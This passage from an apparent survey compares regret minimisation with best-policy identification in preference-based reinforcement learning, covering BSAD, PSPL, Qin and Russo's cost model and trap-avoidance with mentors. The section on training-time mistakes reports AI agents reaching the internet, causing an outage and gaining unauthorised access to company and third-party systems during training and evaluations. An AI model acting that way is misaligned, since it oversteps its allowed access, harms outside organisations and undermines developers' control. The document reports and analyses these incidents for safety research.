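For language models, the numbers are impractically large if each token, the short piece of text a model produces at one step, counts as an action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $A^3$ alone is more than $10^{14}$. BSAD is more useful as evidence of what comparisons can achieve in principle, on problems with few states and actions, than as a method for training a chatbot.

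Zhang and colleagues also use BSAD to keep regret low over $T$ episodes. They set $\delta = 1/T$, run BSAD until it stops, and then follow the policy it found for the remaining episodes, an approach called explore-then-commit. Exploration takes a number of episodes proportional to $\log T$. The policy is wrong with probability of order $1/T$, and the loss from following a wrong policy is at most proportional to $T$, so the expected loss from this error stays below a constant. Total regret therefore grows only as $\log T$. An identification algorithm can thus also achieve slow regret growth, although the factors in the table still multiply the logarithm.

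### When single comparisons mislead

BSAD compares batches because single comparisons can favour the wrong action. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a learner chooses between a safe action, which always gives a reward of 1, and a risky action, which gives a reward of $D$ with probability $1/D$ and $1-\varepsilon$ otherwise. Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number, not the tolerance used earlier.

Take $D = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The risky action's average reward is

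$$0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 0.9 = 1.891,$$

nearly twice that of the safe action. Yet in 99 out of 100 single comparisons, a person sees 0.9 against 1 and correctly prefers the 1. More labels make the problem worse, because the learner becomes ever more certain that the safe action is better. Some randomness in people's choices would not help much either. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the risky action would win about 48% of single comparisons, which is still less than half.

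The reverse case is more worrying for alignment. Suppose an agent has a shortcut that saves a little time in 99 runs out of 100 and deletes the user's files in the other. The shortcut would win 99% of single comparisons with a slower, safe method. A developer who identified the best policy by its win rate would confidently release the dangerous one.

Large enough batches solve the problem. In the example, the risky action wins a comparison of moderately sized batches whenever at least one of its $M$ episodes yields the reward of 100, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^M$. The last column shows $M/\bar{\Delta}^2$, the part of the bound on $K$ that depends on the batch size.

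| Batch size $M$ | Chance that the risky action wins | $M/\bar{\Delta}^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | The wrong action wins |
| 69 | 50.02% | About 2.6 billion |
| 100 | 63% | About 5,600 |
| 250 | 92% | About 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | About 4,000 |

The smallest batch that works is 69, but at that size the win rate is so close to one half that the learner would need an impractically large number of duels. Beyond about 250, larger batches only add episodes. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with $D = 10$, where the number of episodes first fell and then rose as the batches grew. With batches of 2 or 4, BSAD settled on the wrong policy, as expected, because for $D = 10$ the risky action wins more than half the time only with batches of at least 7.

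The developer does not know these probabilities in advance. Zhang and colleagues prove that a batch size on the order of $D^2/\Delta^2$ is always enough, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in average value. In the example, that is about 12,600 before any constant factor, and it depends on a gap that nobody has measured yet. BSAD's guarantee applies only if the batch size $M$ is large enough. If $M$ is too small, the algorithm still stops and reports its usual confidence, but in the wrong policy.

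Large batches are also hard to judge. With $M = 250$, a person would have to compare two batches of 250 results and decide which has the higher average, when two or three very good results outweigh all the rest. Zhang and colleagues assume that the judge always gets this right. They argue that judging batches should not be essentially harder than judging single results unless the batches are unbearably large, and that evaluators could read several responses from each candidate policy before deciding which is better. This seems plausible for five responses from each policy. With hundreds, a person would need a way to record and add up scores, so asking for a preference would no longer be simple.

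### Starting from an imperfect rater's data

BSAD starts with no data, whereas developers usually have a set of old comparisons, some of them careless or mistaken. Agnihotri and colleagues combine such a dataset with new comparisons. They describe the old rater's quality with two numbers. The first, $\beta$, measures how deliberately the rater chooses. At zero the choices are random, and at very high values the rater always picks the option they believe to be better. The second, $\lambda$, measures how close the rater's idea of a good result is to the true reward, since even a very deliberate rater can be wrong about what is good.

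Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), uses the old comparisons to estimate how plausible different reward functions are, and how plausible different models of how actions change the situation are. In every new episode it draws two guesses at random, each made up of a reward function and a model, in proportion to their plausibility. It computes the best policy under each guess, runs both policies once, receives a judgment of which result is better and updates the plausibilities. When the budget of $K$ episodes runs out, it returns the best policy under the most plausible guess.

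This is a version of top-two sampling, which compares two candidates that could each be the best. The two candidates lead to the same behaviour where the evidence is clear and differ where it is not, so the comparisons tend to be about questions that affect the final choice.

Agnihotri and colleagues prove a bound on simple regret which, without constants and logarithmic factors, is

$$\sqrt{\delta_2 \cdot \frac{S^2 A H^3}{K}}.$$

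Here $\delta_2$ limits the probability that a policy estimated from the old data alone would be poor. Quadrupling the number of new episodes halves the bound. If better old data reduce $\delta_2$ by a factor of 100, the bound falls tenfold, as it would with a hundredfold increase in new episodes. In the paper's formula, $\delta_2$ shrinks exponentially as the old dataset grows.

That exponential improvement is hard to accept for large problems. The formula for $\delta_2$ depends on the number of old comparisons and the rater's error rate, but not directly on the number of states. Yet a hundred comparisons provide little information about a million states. The bound also provides no stopping rule. It shows that the policy is probably good after $K$ episodes, but the user has to choose $K$ beforehand.

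In simulations, PSPL had lower regret than two earlier algorithms on RiverSwim and MountainCar, two small standard test problems, but one of those algorithms had no access to the old comparisons. Agnihotri and colleagues also applied PSPL to image generation with a dataset of over 500,000 human preferences. Its images had higher final rewards than those from the one other algorithm they tested.

PSPL is in some tension with Liu and colleagues' results. It draws two guesses and acts on both, which is close to their rule for live users, and that rule did worst at improving the final model. The tasks are too different for the results to contradict each other, but PSPL's bound on simple regret does not show that its way of choosing comparisons is the best one for language models.

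### Ten times fewer labels for the same result

Google DeepMind has provided the most impressive evidence that a learner can save labels by choosing its comparisons well. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts about writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the human rater. It sampled its choices using probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model.

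For each prompt, the learner generates 16 responses, sampling each token from the five most probable so that the responses vary. A set of 100 small neural networks then predicts the winner of each pair, and the learner asks the rater about the pair on which these predictions differ most. After every 64 prompts, the learner updates the reward model and the language model.

In the evaluation, the trained model instead always picks the most probable token when it responds to 1,000 new prompts, and the simulated rater compares each response with the original model's. The score therefore does not depend on the quality of the responses that the learner showed during training, which is appropriate under best policy identification.

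With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the performance of ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. Part of the tenfold gain comes from constant updating rather than the choice of pairs, because the offline method gathers all its comparisons from the original model before training. An online learner that chose its pairs at random also did much better than the offline one, though not as well as the full method. If each comparison cost five dollars, the full method would cut the bill from $1 million to less than $100,000.

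Asghari and colleagues selected the most uncertain pair, the kind of rule that came second in Liu and colleagues' test, and did not try a rule that also favours good responses. Their method may therefore have room for improvement. They also tried training without a reward model, as Zhang and colleagues propose, and these attempts beat offline RLHF but were not competitive with their own online method. At least for large language models, this counts against Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that reward models may be unnecessary.

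The experiment's main weakness is that the same simulated rater provided the labels and judged the result. The experiment shows that the learner can quickly find out what one fixed judge prefers. Real annotators disagree with one another, get tired and make mistakes that a Bradley-Terry model does not describe, so the saving could be smaller with them.

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method with one million labels would match offline RLHF with one billion, a 1,000-fold gain. They extrapolated this from curves fitted to experiments that stopped at about 200,000 labels, so the offline prediction is for 5,000 times as many labels as they tested. They also assumed that both methods' win rates against the original model would keep rising towards 100%. The gain would be larger than predicted if the offline method levelled off early, because no number of labels would let it catch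 up, but it could be much smaller if the new method levelled off first.

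## The case for weighing training costs against deployment costs

Cumulative regret and best policy identification can also be treated as two ends of one scale. A developer would then estimate the harm from mistakes both during training and after release, and choose the learning method that minimises the total. Qin and Russo (2024) develop this idea for bandit problems in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*. They point out that companies testing products with bandit algorithms often end the test by giving everyone the winning option. An algorithm that minimises regret never makes that commitment, while an identification algorithm doesn't account for how the test affects the people in it.

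### An experiment that can stop

In Qin and Russo's model, an experimenter serves a population of $N$ people one at a time. For each person the experimenter either tries one of several options and observes the result, or stops and gives everyone who is left the same option, with no chance to change it later. Each trial costs the gap $\Delta_i$ of the option tried plus a fixed charge $\ell$, which might represent staff time or the price of a label. If the experiment stops after $\tau$ trials and the experimenter deploys option $J$, the expected total cost is

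$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}(\ell+\Delta_{I_t}) + (N-\tau)\,\Delta_J\right].$$

The theory also allows any other positive cost $C_i$ for a trial of option $i$, such as the price of a drug. For very large populations, Qin and Russo prove that no method that works on every problem can have a total cost much below

$$\ln N\sum_{i}\frac{C_i}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu_i,\bar\mu_i)},$$

where the sum runs over the inferior options. Here $\bar\mu_i$ lies between the average rewards of option $i$ and the best option, and it moves towards the best option's average as that option's share of the trials grows. The KL term measures how much evidence an average trial of option $i$ provides against the hypothesis that its average reward is really $\bar\mu_i$.

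If $\ell$ is close to zero, trials of the best option are almost free. The cheapest method then spends nearly all its trials on that option, $\bar\mu_i$ approaches $\mu^*$, and the formula becomes

$$\ln N\sum_{i}\frac{\Delta_i}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu_i,\mu^*)}.$$

This is the limit on cumulative regret that Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985. If $\ell$ is very large, the gaps hardly matter because every trial has about the same cost, so the shortest experiment has the lowest total cost. The formula then gives Garivier and Kaufmann's characteristic time for identification.

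Here the population size $N$ determines the failure probability $\delta$, which Garivier and Kaufmann leave the user to choose. Qin and Russo's stopping rule keeps the probability of stopping with the wrong option at or below $1/N$. The expected loss after deployment is therefore at most $N \times 1/N$ times the largest gap, which is tiny, so almost all the cost comes from the experiment. $N$ thus determines how much evidence the experimenter needs, and the costs of the trials determine the cheapest way to get it.

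### Top-two Thompson sampling

Once ordinary Thompson sampling assigns a high probability to one option being best, it rarely plays the others, so it is slow to rule them out. Top-two Thompson sampling draws hypotheses until two different options have each come out best. It plays the first, the leader, with probability $p$ and otherwise plays the second, the challenger. Setting $p=1$ gives ordinary Thompson sampling, and in the long run $p$ is the share of trials that the best option receives.

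Qin and Russo prove that adjusting $p$ is enough to reach the lowest possible cost for a wide range of trial costs, at least when rewards are normally distributed and no two options have the same average reward. They also provide a rule that sets $p$ during the experiment, favouring whichever of the two options has had fewer trials or has a lower trial cost.

They simulated six options with average rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a population of $10^8$. They ran each method 10,000 times, stopping each run when the leading option was about 5.9 standard errors ahead of every other. The large-population formulas give these results for the same six options:

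| Share of trials on the best option | Trials before stopping | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 44.6% | about 4,150 | about 620 |
| 70% | about 5,500 | about 490 |
| 90% | about 14,200 | about 440 |
| 99% | about 135,500 | about 420 |

The top row has the shortest possible experiment, and the bottom row has very close to the lowest possible regret. Moving from 99% to 90% makes the experiment about 90% shorter and adds only 4% to regret. In the simulation, experiments were also much shorter for a negligible increase in regret. For comparison, giving all 100 million people the second-best option would produce a regret of 20 million.

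This mild trade-off holds beyond the example. For any $p$ of at least one third, Qin and Russo prove that the experiment is at most $1/(1-p)$ times as long as the shortest possible one and that regret is at most $1/p$ times the minimum. With a fair coin ($p = 1/2$), both are therefore at most twice their minimum. The experiment becomes unboundedly long relative to $\ln N$ only if the developer insists on the lowest possible regret.

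### Why costs do not affect the division of exploration

An experiment can't stop until it has ruled out every inferior option. If it rules out the worst option long before the second-best, its last trials of the worst option were wasted, even if their cost was low. The most efficient experiment therefore builds up evidence against every inferior option at the same rate. Once the best option's share of trials is fixed, only one way of dividing the remaining trials achieves this, and it depends on the gaps and the noise but not on the costs.

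Trying a high-cost option less often would make it the last one left to rule out, which would prolong the whole experiment. The experimenter can instead reduce the cost of exploring such options by trying the best option more often, which makes its comparison with every other option more precise. Costs therefore affect the division only through $p$, and in the six-option example this effect is small. The second-best option receives about 80% of the exploration in the shortest experiment and about 68% when $p$ is 99%.

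Dividing trials poorly among the options can increase both the number of trials needed and the regret. In their simulation, Qin and Russo compared top-two Thompson sampling with epsilon-greedy, a rule that usually plays the option with the best record but sometimes picks one at random. When epsilon-greedy picks at random 40% of the time, each inferior option gets about 7% of the trials, including the obviously worst one. By the same formulas, epsilon-greedy would need about 15,200 trials and incur a regret of about 3,000. Top-two Thompson sampling with $p = 0.7$ needs about 5,500 trials and has a regret of about 490.

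In the limit, differences in harm between wrong choices don't matter. The probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially as evidence accumulates, so ruling out a choice that is ten times as harmful takes only about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ more units of evidence, on top of the $\ln 10^8 \approx 18.4$ that every inferior option requires. In alignment, however, some wrong choices could be a million times as harmful as others. Ruling those out would take about 75% more evidence at this population size, so a developer should still test a potentially dangerous option more than the limiting theory suggests.

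### Identification with the least regret

*Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification* (Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues, 2019) had already introduced an algorithm with a similar tuning parameter. Like a standard regret-minimising algorithm, it plays the option whose average reward plus a margin of error is highest, but it multiplies the margin by a number $\alpha$. It stops when the margins, without the multiplier, no longer overlap. With $\alpha = 1$, regret is low but nothing limits how long a decision takes. With larger values, the algorithm samples the options more evenly and usually decides sooner. Degenne and colleagues prove only upper bounds, so their results don't show how close the algorithm comes to the best possible trade-off.

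If labels are free but bad responses do harm, a developer would want to identify the best option with a stated confidence while incurring as little regret as possible. Yang, Tan and Jin (2026) study this problem in *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret*. They find that the lowest possible regret follows Lai and Robbins' formula, with $\ln(1/\delta)$ in place of $\ln N$.

They also prove that any method with this minimal regret needs a number of trials that grows faster than $\ln(1/\delta)$. Such a method tries each inferior option only as often as it would need to if it already knew the best option's average exactly. It must therefore estimate that average very precisely, which takes many trials of the best option. Those trials add nothing to regret, but they would be expensive if each required a paid label.

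The difference in regret can be large. When one response satisfies people 99% of the time and another 1%, the fastest method for identifying the better one tries both equally often. By Yang and colleagues' formulas, its regret is about 3.5 times the minimum.

### When the theory applies

Qin and Russo assume that the benefit of deploying a better option far outweighs the cost of the experiment. They say their results are not appropriate for small populations, relatively expensive experiments or nearly undetectable differences between options. In these cases it may be better to deploy an inferior option quickly than to run a long experiment. For instance, if the population in the six-option example were 1,000 instead of 100 million, the formula for the shortest experiment would give about 1,560 trials, more than the entire population.

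The theory also assumes the experimenter can stop at any time, while developers often have a fixed budget of labels. Qin and Russo note that nobody has an equally exact theory for experiments whose length is fixed in advance.

### A million labels and a trillion responses

For a rough calculation about alignment, suppose a developer trains a model on $n$ labels and the model then gives $N$ responses to users. Scale the rewards so that a single response can lose at most one unit. Let $c$ be the cost of a mistake in training relative to the same mistake after release. Leaving out the price of labels, the total cost is

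$$c\,R_n + N\,r_n.$$

Suppose training uses a million labels, the released model gives a trillion responses, and its simple regret is $10^{-4}$. The loss after release is then $10^{12}\times 10^{-4} = 10^8$ units. If every response in training were as bad as possible, the training loss would be $10^6$ units when $c=1$. The final model's quality therefore matters more than the training loss unless a training mistake counts more than 100 times as much as a deployment mistake. If the average loss per training round is 0.1 units, $c$ has to exceed 1,000 for the training loss to matter more.

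Reducing simple regret by just 1%, from $10^{-4}$ to $0.99\times10^{-4}$, saves $10^6$ units after release, which is as much as could be lost during all of training.

A simple regret of $10^{-4}$ is plausible for a very small problem. If a developer tries two responses 500,000 times each and both satisfy people about half the time, the standard error of the difference is 0.001. Recommending the response with the better record then gives an expected simple regret of at most about $1.7\times10^{-4}$, whatever the true gap between them. A language model must answer a huge variety of prompts, so its simple regret is probably much larger, which would strengthen the case for identification.

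Training losses still matter, because if two training methods produce equally good models, the one with less regret is better. The developer also pays for labels, so in Qin and Russo's model a round that shows response $i$ costs $\ell + c\Delta_i$. The developer should learn as quickly as possible when bad drafts do little harm compared with the price of a label. If they do much more harm than that, the developer should show more good responses along the way while aiming for the same certainty about the final model.

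### The cost of a mistake during training

When an annotator reads draft summaries, $c$ is probably below 1, because nobody relies on the drafts. This reason doesn't apply to agents that can run code and use networks, since their actions in training or testing can affect real systems.

At least one documented case comes from training itself. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in reinforcement learning runs in May and June 2026 communicated with one another and reached the internet, although many of their training environments were meant to prevent both. By 4 July, agent activity had caused an internal service outage. Later that month, during cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to parts of the company's research infrastructure and to the systems of Hugging Face, an AI model hosting platform, and obtained limited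 private data.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

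Most of these incidents happened in evaluations, so a strict count of training regret would leave them out. But evaluations come before the release decision, and in Qin and Russo's model everything before that decision is part of the experiment.

The developers also lost time. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and OpenAI describes "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for pre-release models for several weeks, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

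Regulatory fines could add to these costs. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission could open formal investigations of both companies as early as December 2026, though the Commission says it has only requested information so far. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, but the law exempts research.

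Such incidents could push $c$ above 100 if they were frequent and harmful enough. At the rate Anthropic found, a million runs would include about 43 with unauthorised access. To match the $10^8$ units lost after release, each of these runs would have to cause a loss of about 2.35 million units. If one completely failed response wastes ten cents' worth of a user's time, that is $10 million in total, or $235,000 for each of these runs. An intrusion followed by weeks of paused training could plausibly cost more than $235,000, although neither company has published a figure. However, the rate comes from tests that told models to break into computers, so it would be far too high for most training.

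A fair comparison also has to include the harm that the same behaviour would do after release. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around the model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure in one evaluation more than 100-fold. Anthropic states that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. For this kind of mistake, then, $c$ could plausibly be around 100 simply because the developers tested their models without the protections that users get.

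That makes $c$ partly a choice. A developer can reduce it by adding safeguards to training, without giving up informative experiments. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all reinforcement learning that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such monitoring seems a better response than switching to an algorithm that explores less, since low average regret would not by itself prevent a rare intrusion. But monitoring would not be enough if the harm were so severe that no finite $c$ could represent it.

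### How long a model stays in use

A trillion responses is a lot for one model. At 400 million requests a day, Cursor's Tab model would take nearly seven years to reach that number. $N$ depends on how many responses a model gives before another replaces it.

The following table uses the same million labels and simple regret of $10^{-4}$. The last column shows how harmful training mistakes would have to be for the maximum training loss to equal the loss after release.

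| Use before replacement | $N$ | Loss after release | Break-even $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trillion responses above | $10^{12}$ | $10^8$ | 100 |
| 400 million a day for three months | $3.6\times10^{10}$ | $3.6\times10^6$ | 3.6 |
| 400 million a day for two hours | about $3.3\times10^7$ | about 3,300 | about 0.003 |

When a developer releases a new model every three months, the case for identification is much weaker than the trillion-response example suggests. But the table understates the value of good training data, because the developer can reuse labels for the next model. The value of a label that improves four successive models should include its benefit to the responses of all four.

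When a model is updated every few hours, as Cursor's Tab and Composer are, training and deployment largely merge, because each response both serves a user and provides training data. A mistake then does the same harm under either label, and collecting feedback takes almost no extra effort. Cursor is therefore near the regret end of Qin and Russo's scale, where Christiano's argument about the delay between updates also applies. Cursor still tests each version before release, so it makes a small deployment decision every few hours.

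A developer can't use Qin and Russo's model to decide when to stop such updates for good, because it assumes that each option's average reward never changes, but a programmer's needs change with every new project and software library. In the model, further learning eventually stops being worthwhile. For a coding assistant, committing to a final version could become a worse mistake than continuing to learn.

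## The case that neither objective suffices when mistakes are irreversible

Weighing harm during training against harm during deployment works only if every mistake does a finite amount of harm that later success can outweigh. Most guarantees for cumulative regret and best policy identification rest on a similar assumption. But a self-driving car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards, and a learner can't safely find out which actions are fatal by trying them. Several researchers therefore argue that a safe learner needs some other way to know which actions are dangerous.

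### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow at least in proportion to time, whatever the learner does next. The simplest example has two buttons. In one environment, button A earns a point each round the learner presses it, but pressing B even once leads to a state that earns nothing forever. In the other environment, the buttons are swapped.

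Before its first press, the learner has no information about which environment it is in. If it presses A with probability $p$, its expected regret over $T$ rounds is at least $(1-p)(T-1)$ in the first environment and at least $p(T-1)$ in the second. These bounds add up to $T-1$, so one of them is at least $(T-1)/2$. Over 10,000 rounds, any learner has an expected loss of at least about 5,000 points in one of the two environments, and its average regret per round there does not approach zero as $T$ grows.

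A learner that presses a button at random identifies the best policy with certainty after one trial, because a single press reveals which button is right. But half the time, that press also traps the learner, so it can no longer use the policy.

Most published guarantees assume that mistakes are reversible. Some rule out traps, states from which the learner cannot recover, as Christiano's low-stakes condition does. Others assume the learner returns to the start after each episode. BSAD depends on such restarts, and because it steers towards rarely seen situations regardless of how good they are, it would steer into traps. Some definitions of regret compare the learner only with the best it could still do from its current state. Under these definitions, a learner in a trap has no further regret, because every action earns zero reward. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret of this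 kind on sufficiently general problems eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Why Kosoy keeps regret as the target

Kosoy nevertheless keeps regret bounds as the target of the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, researchers could prove that an AI design is aligned under stated assumptions. Kosoy's overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), argues for guarantees that hold in each possible environment instead of on average over many. People live in only one universe, and a learner that does well on average could do badly in that one. A regret bound also limits how long learning takes, which matters if an AI system has to learn human values in a practical amount of time.

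Even if the goal is only the best average performance, approximating the optimal policy is NP-hard when there are traps, so no known efficient algorithm can do it in every case. This is true even with only a few hypotheses about the environment and no randomness in any of them.

### Delegation to an adviser

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can act or defer to an adviser, such as a human operator, and observe the adviser's choice. Kosoy assumes that the adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap and always has at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action.

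The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the adviser behaves in it. It uses Thompson sampling to draw a hypothesis, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Before each action, it checks the action against every hypothesis it has not discarded. If the adviser would never take the action under one of them, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent delegates to the adviser. The agent updates the probabilities of the hypotheses as it learns and discards any hypothesis that has become very unlikely.

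In the two-button example, the agent has to delegate only once. Suppose it draws the hypothesis that A is safe. Under the other hypothesis the adviser would never press A, so the agent delegates. The adviser presses A, which rules out the other hypothesis, and after that the agent can press A itself.

For an agent that plans over roughly $T$ rounds, Kosoy proves that regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations no faster than about $T^{1/4}$. Ignoring other factors, the bounds at $T = 10^8$ are a million points of regret and 100 delegations. But both bounds also grow roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses make them 1,000 times higher. The regret bound then exceeds all the reward available unless the agent plans over more than about $10^{12}$ rounds, and a realistic model of the world would need far more than 100 hypotheses. The result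 is therefore valuable mainly as a proof that a learner can avoid traps without constant supervision.

### Whether people avoid traps by learning

The adviser's own knowledge of traps also needs explaining. Kosoy has suggested that humanity avoided them mainly because it lives in a fairly forgiving environment. A single person or small group could rarely do anything that would ruin everyone, so each human life was a bit like one episode, and later generations could learn from its mistakes.

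A commenter on the agenda objected that people avoid traps by thinking and not only by learning. For example, people did not need to start nuclear wars to learn to avoid them. Kosoy replied that "learning" in this theory means only that the environment is unknown at first. It does not restrict how the learner reasons, and a learner that already has good evidence against an action doesn't need to try it.

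The reply seems right about the two buttons, where thinking would not help without more information. But the commenter also argued that an algorithm safe only in forgiving environments is not safe in the real world. For decisions that affect a whole civilisation, the commenter would give up regret bounds and rely on good initial beliefs. Kosoy worries that an agent relying on its beliefs alone can become paranoid. If it thinks that raising its left arm might well send it to hell, it will never raise the arm and never find out otherwise. An adviser could settle the question by raising an arm, which is a good argument for delegation whoever is right about regret bounds.

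### A product instead of a sum

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. In each round $t$, the learner sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The probability of avoiding it in every round is therefore the product of the payoffs. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, regret is

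$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The aim is for this regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, while the learner asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds. The learner never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner has a 1% chance of catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds. If regret were a sum, it would be $10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 100$. This equals $\sqrt{T}$, and standard theory counts regret that grows at that rate as success. But the learner's chance of surviving all 10,000 rounds is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $2\times10^{-44}$. In the following table, the summed regret is $\sqrt{T}$ for each number of rounds.

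| Rounds | Risk per round | Summed regret | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | about 0.003% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | about $2\times10^{-44}$ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | about $3\times10^{-435}$ |

The average regret per round falls tenfold from each row to the next, yet survival becomes far less likely. If the risks in all rounds add up to $S$, the chance of survival is at most $e^{-S}$, however the risk is spread over the rounds. Even logarithmic regret would be too high. Over 10,000 rounds, the total would be $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.2, and the chance of survival would be at most 1 in 10,000. If the total stopped growing at 1, the chance would still be at most 37%. For a 99% chance of survival, the total must be about 0.01, which over 10,000 rounds means an average risk of one in a million per round.

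Identification has the same problem after release. Even a policy within $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ of the best one may be unsafe if that shortfall is a chance of catastrophe each time someone uses the model. The chance of 10,000 uses without a catastrophe is then also only about 37%.

### When a limited amount of help is enough

A learner that seldom asks for help has to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume "local generalization", which means that copying what the mentor would do for a similar input is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do for the current one. The difference in risk is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the two inputs.

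This assumption alone is not enough. If the learner asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as $T$ grows, which means the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk that is highest in the middle of the section. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so asking about one section provides no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, and $L = 1$. The learner never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and in those it can only guess. The wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and the learner takes it in about 45% of all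 rounds. The average risk per round is tiny, but the risks add up to about 11 over all rounds, which leaves roughly a 1 in 80,000 chance of survival.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, meaning that a learner can predict most of the mentor's answers after seeing enough of them. For example, a doctor might approve every dose below some fixed limit, and the learner would only need to find that limit. Formally, the class must have finite VC dimension, which measures how many independent answers its policies can give, and the inputs must not be too concentrated. If an adversary can choose the inputs freely, the class must meet the stricter condition of finite Littlestone dimension.

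The learner gives each candidate policy a weight and reduces the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights, but asks for help if the mentor has never taken the proposed action for a similar enough input. It also occasionally asks at random. The weights keep mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each mistake. With inputs described by a single number and a million rounds, the bound allows about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.01% to the chance of catastrophe, or about 1% in total. The learner asks roughly 100,000 questions. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

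### Irreversible changes in a multi-step environment

In this model, a learner can succeed by being safe, even if it achieves nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to multi-step environments where some changes are irreversible, nobody resets the learner, and the learner must also earn a high reward. Regret here is the difference between the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point and what the learner earns. If the mentor reaches a good state and the learner falls into a trap, the learner loses reward in every later round, so its regret reflects the trap.

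They prove that any learner that avoids catastrophe well enough in the earlier sense also has low regret here. The earlier result also holds when regret is a sum. If that sum is at most $R$ for every risk function that fits the assumptions, regret in the multi-step environment is at most $(T+1)R$. Roughly, $R$ limits the chance that the learner ends up in worse states than the mentor would, and those states can reduce reward by at most one unit per round. Total regret grows more slowly than $T$ because $R$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, whereas the bound would be useless if $R$ were constant.

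Low regret in this sense still does not quite guarantee safety, because a catastrophe in the last 1% of rounds reduces the total reward by at most 1% of the possible total. The product remains the better measure when harm continues after the last round.

The number of questions is a serious practical limit. If $n$ numbers describe each state, the bound on the share of rounds with a question shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Without constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

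| Numbers describing a state | Share of rounds with a question after a million rounds | Rounds until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{404}$ |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. A coding agent's state would take far more than 100 numbers to describe, so the agent would need almost constant supervision unless its situations varied in only a few important ways.

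### Mentors for models that are more capable than people

Both approaches need someone who knows which actions are dangerous. The 2024 and 2025 guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. A mentor with a one in a million chance of catastrophe per round has only a 37% chance of getting through a million rounds without one, and a learner with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues answer that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that applications without such a mentor may be better avoided.

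Kosoy's agent can do better than its adviser, because it can learn which of the adviser's occasional choices is best and make that choice every time. But it cannot safely rely on actions the adviser would never take, so it gains nothing from strategies that no person would think of. The assumption that the adviser never enters a trap also becomes doubtful once the agent has changed the situation. The commenter gave the example of an AI system that, partway through building a nuclear reactor, hands control to an adviser who doesn't understand reactors.

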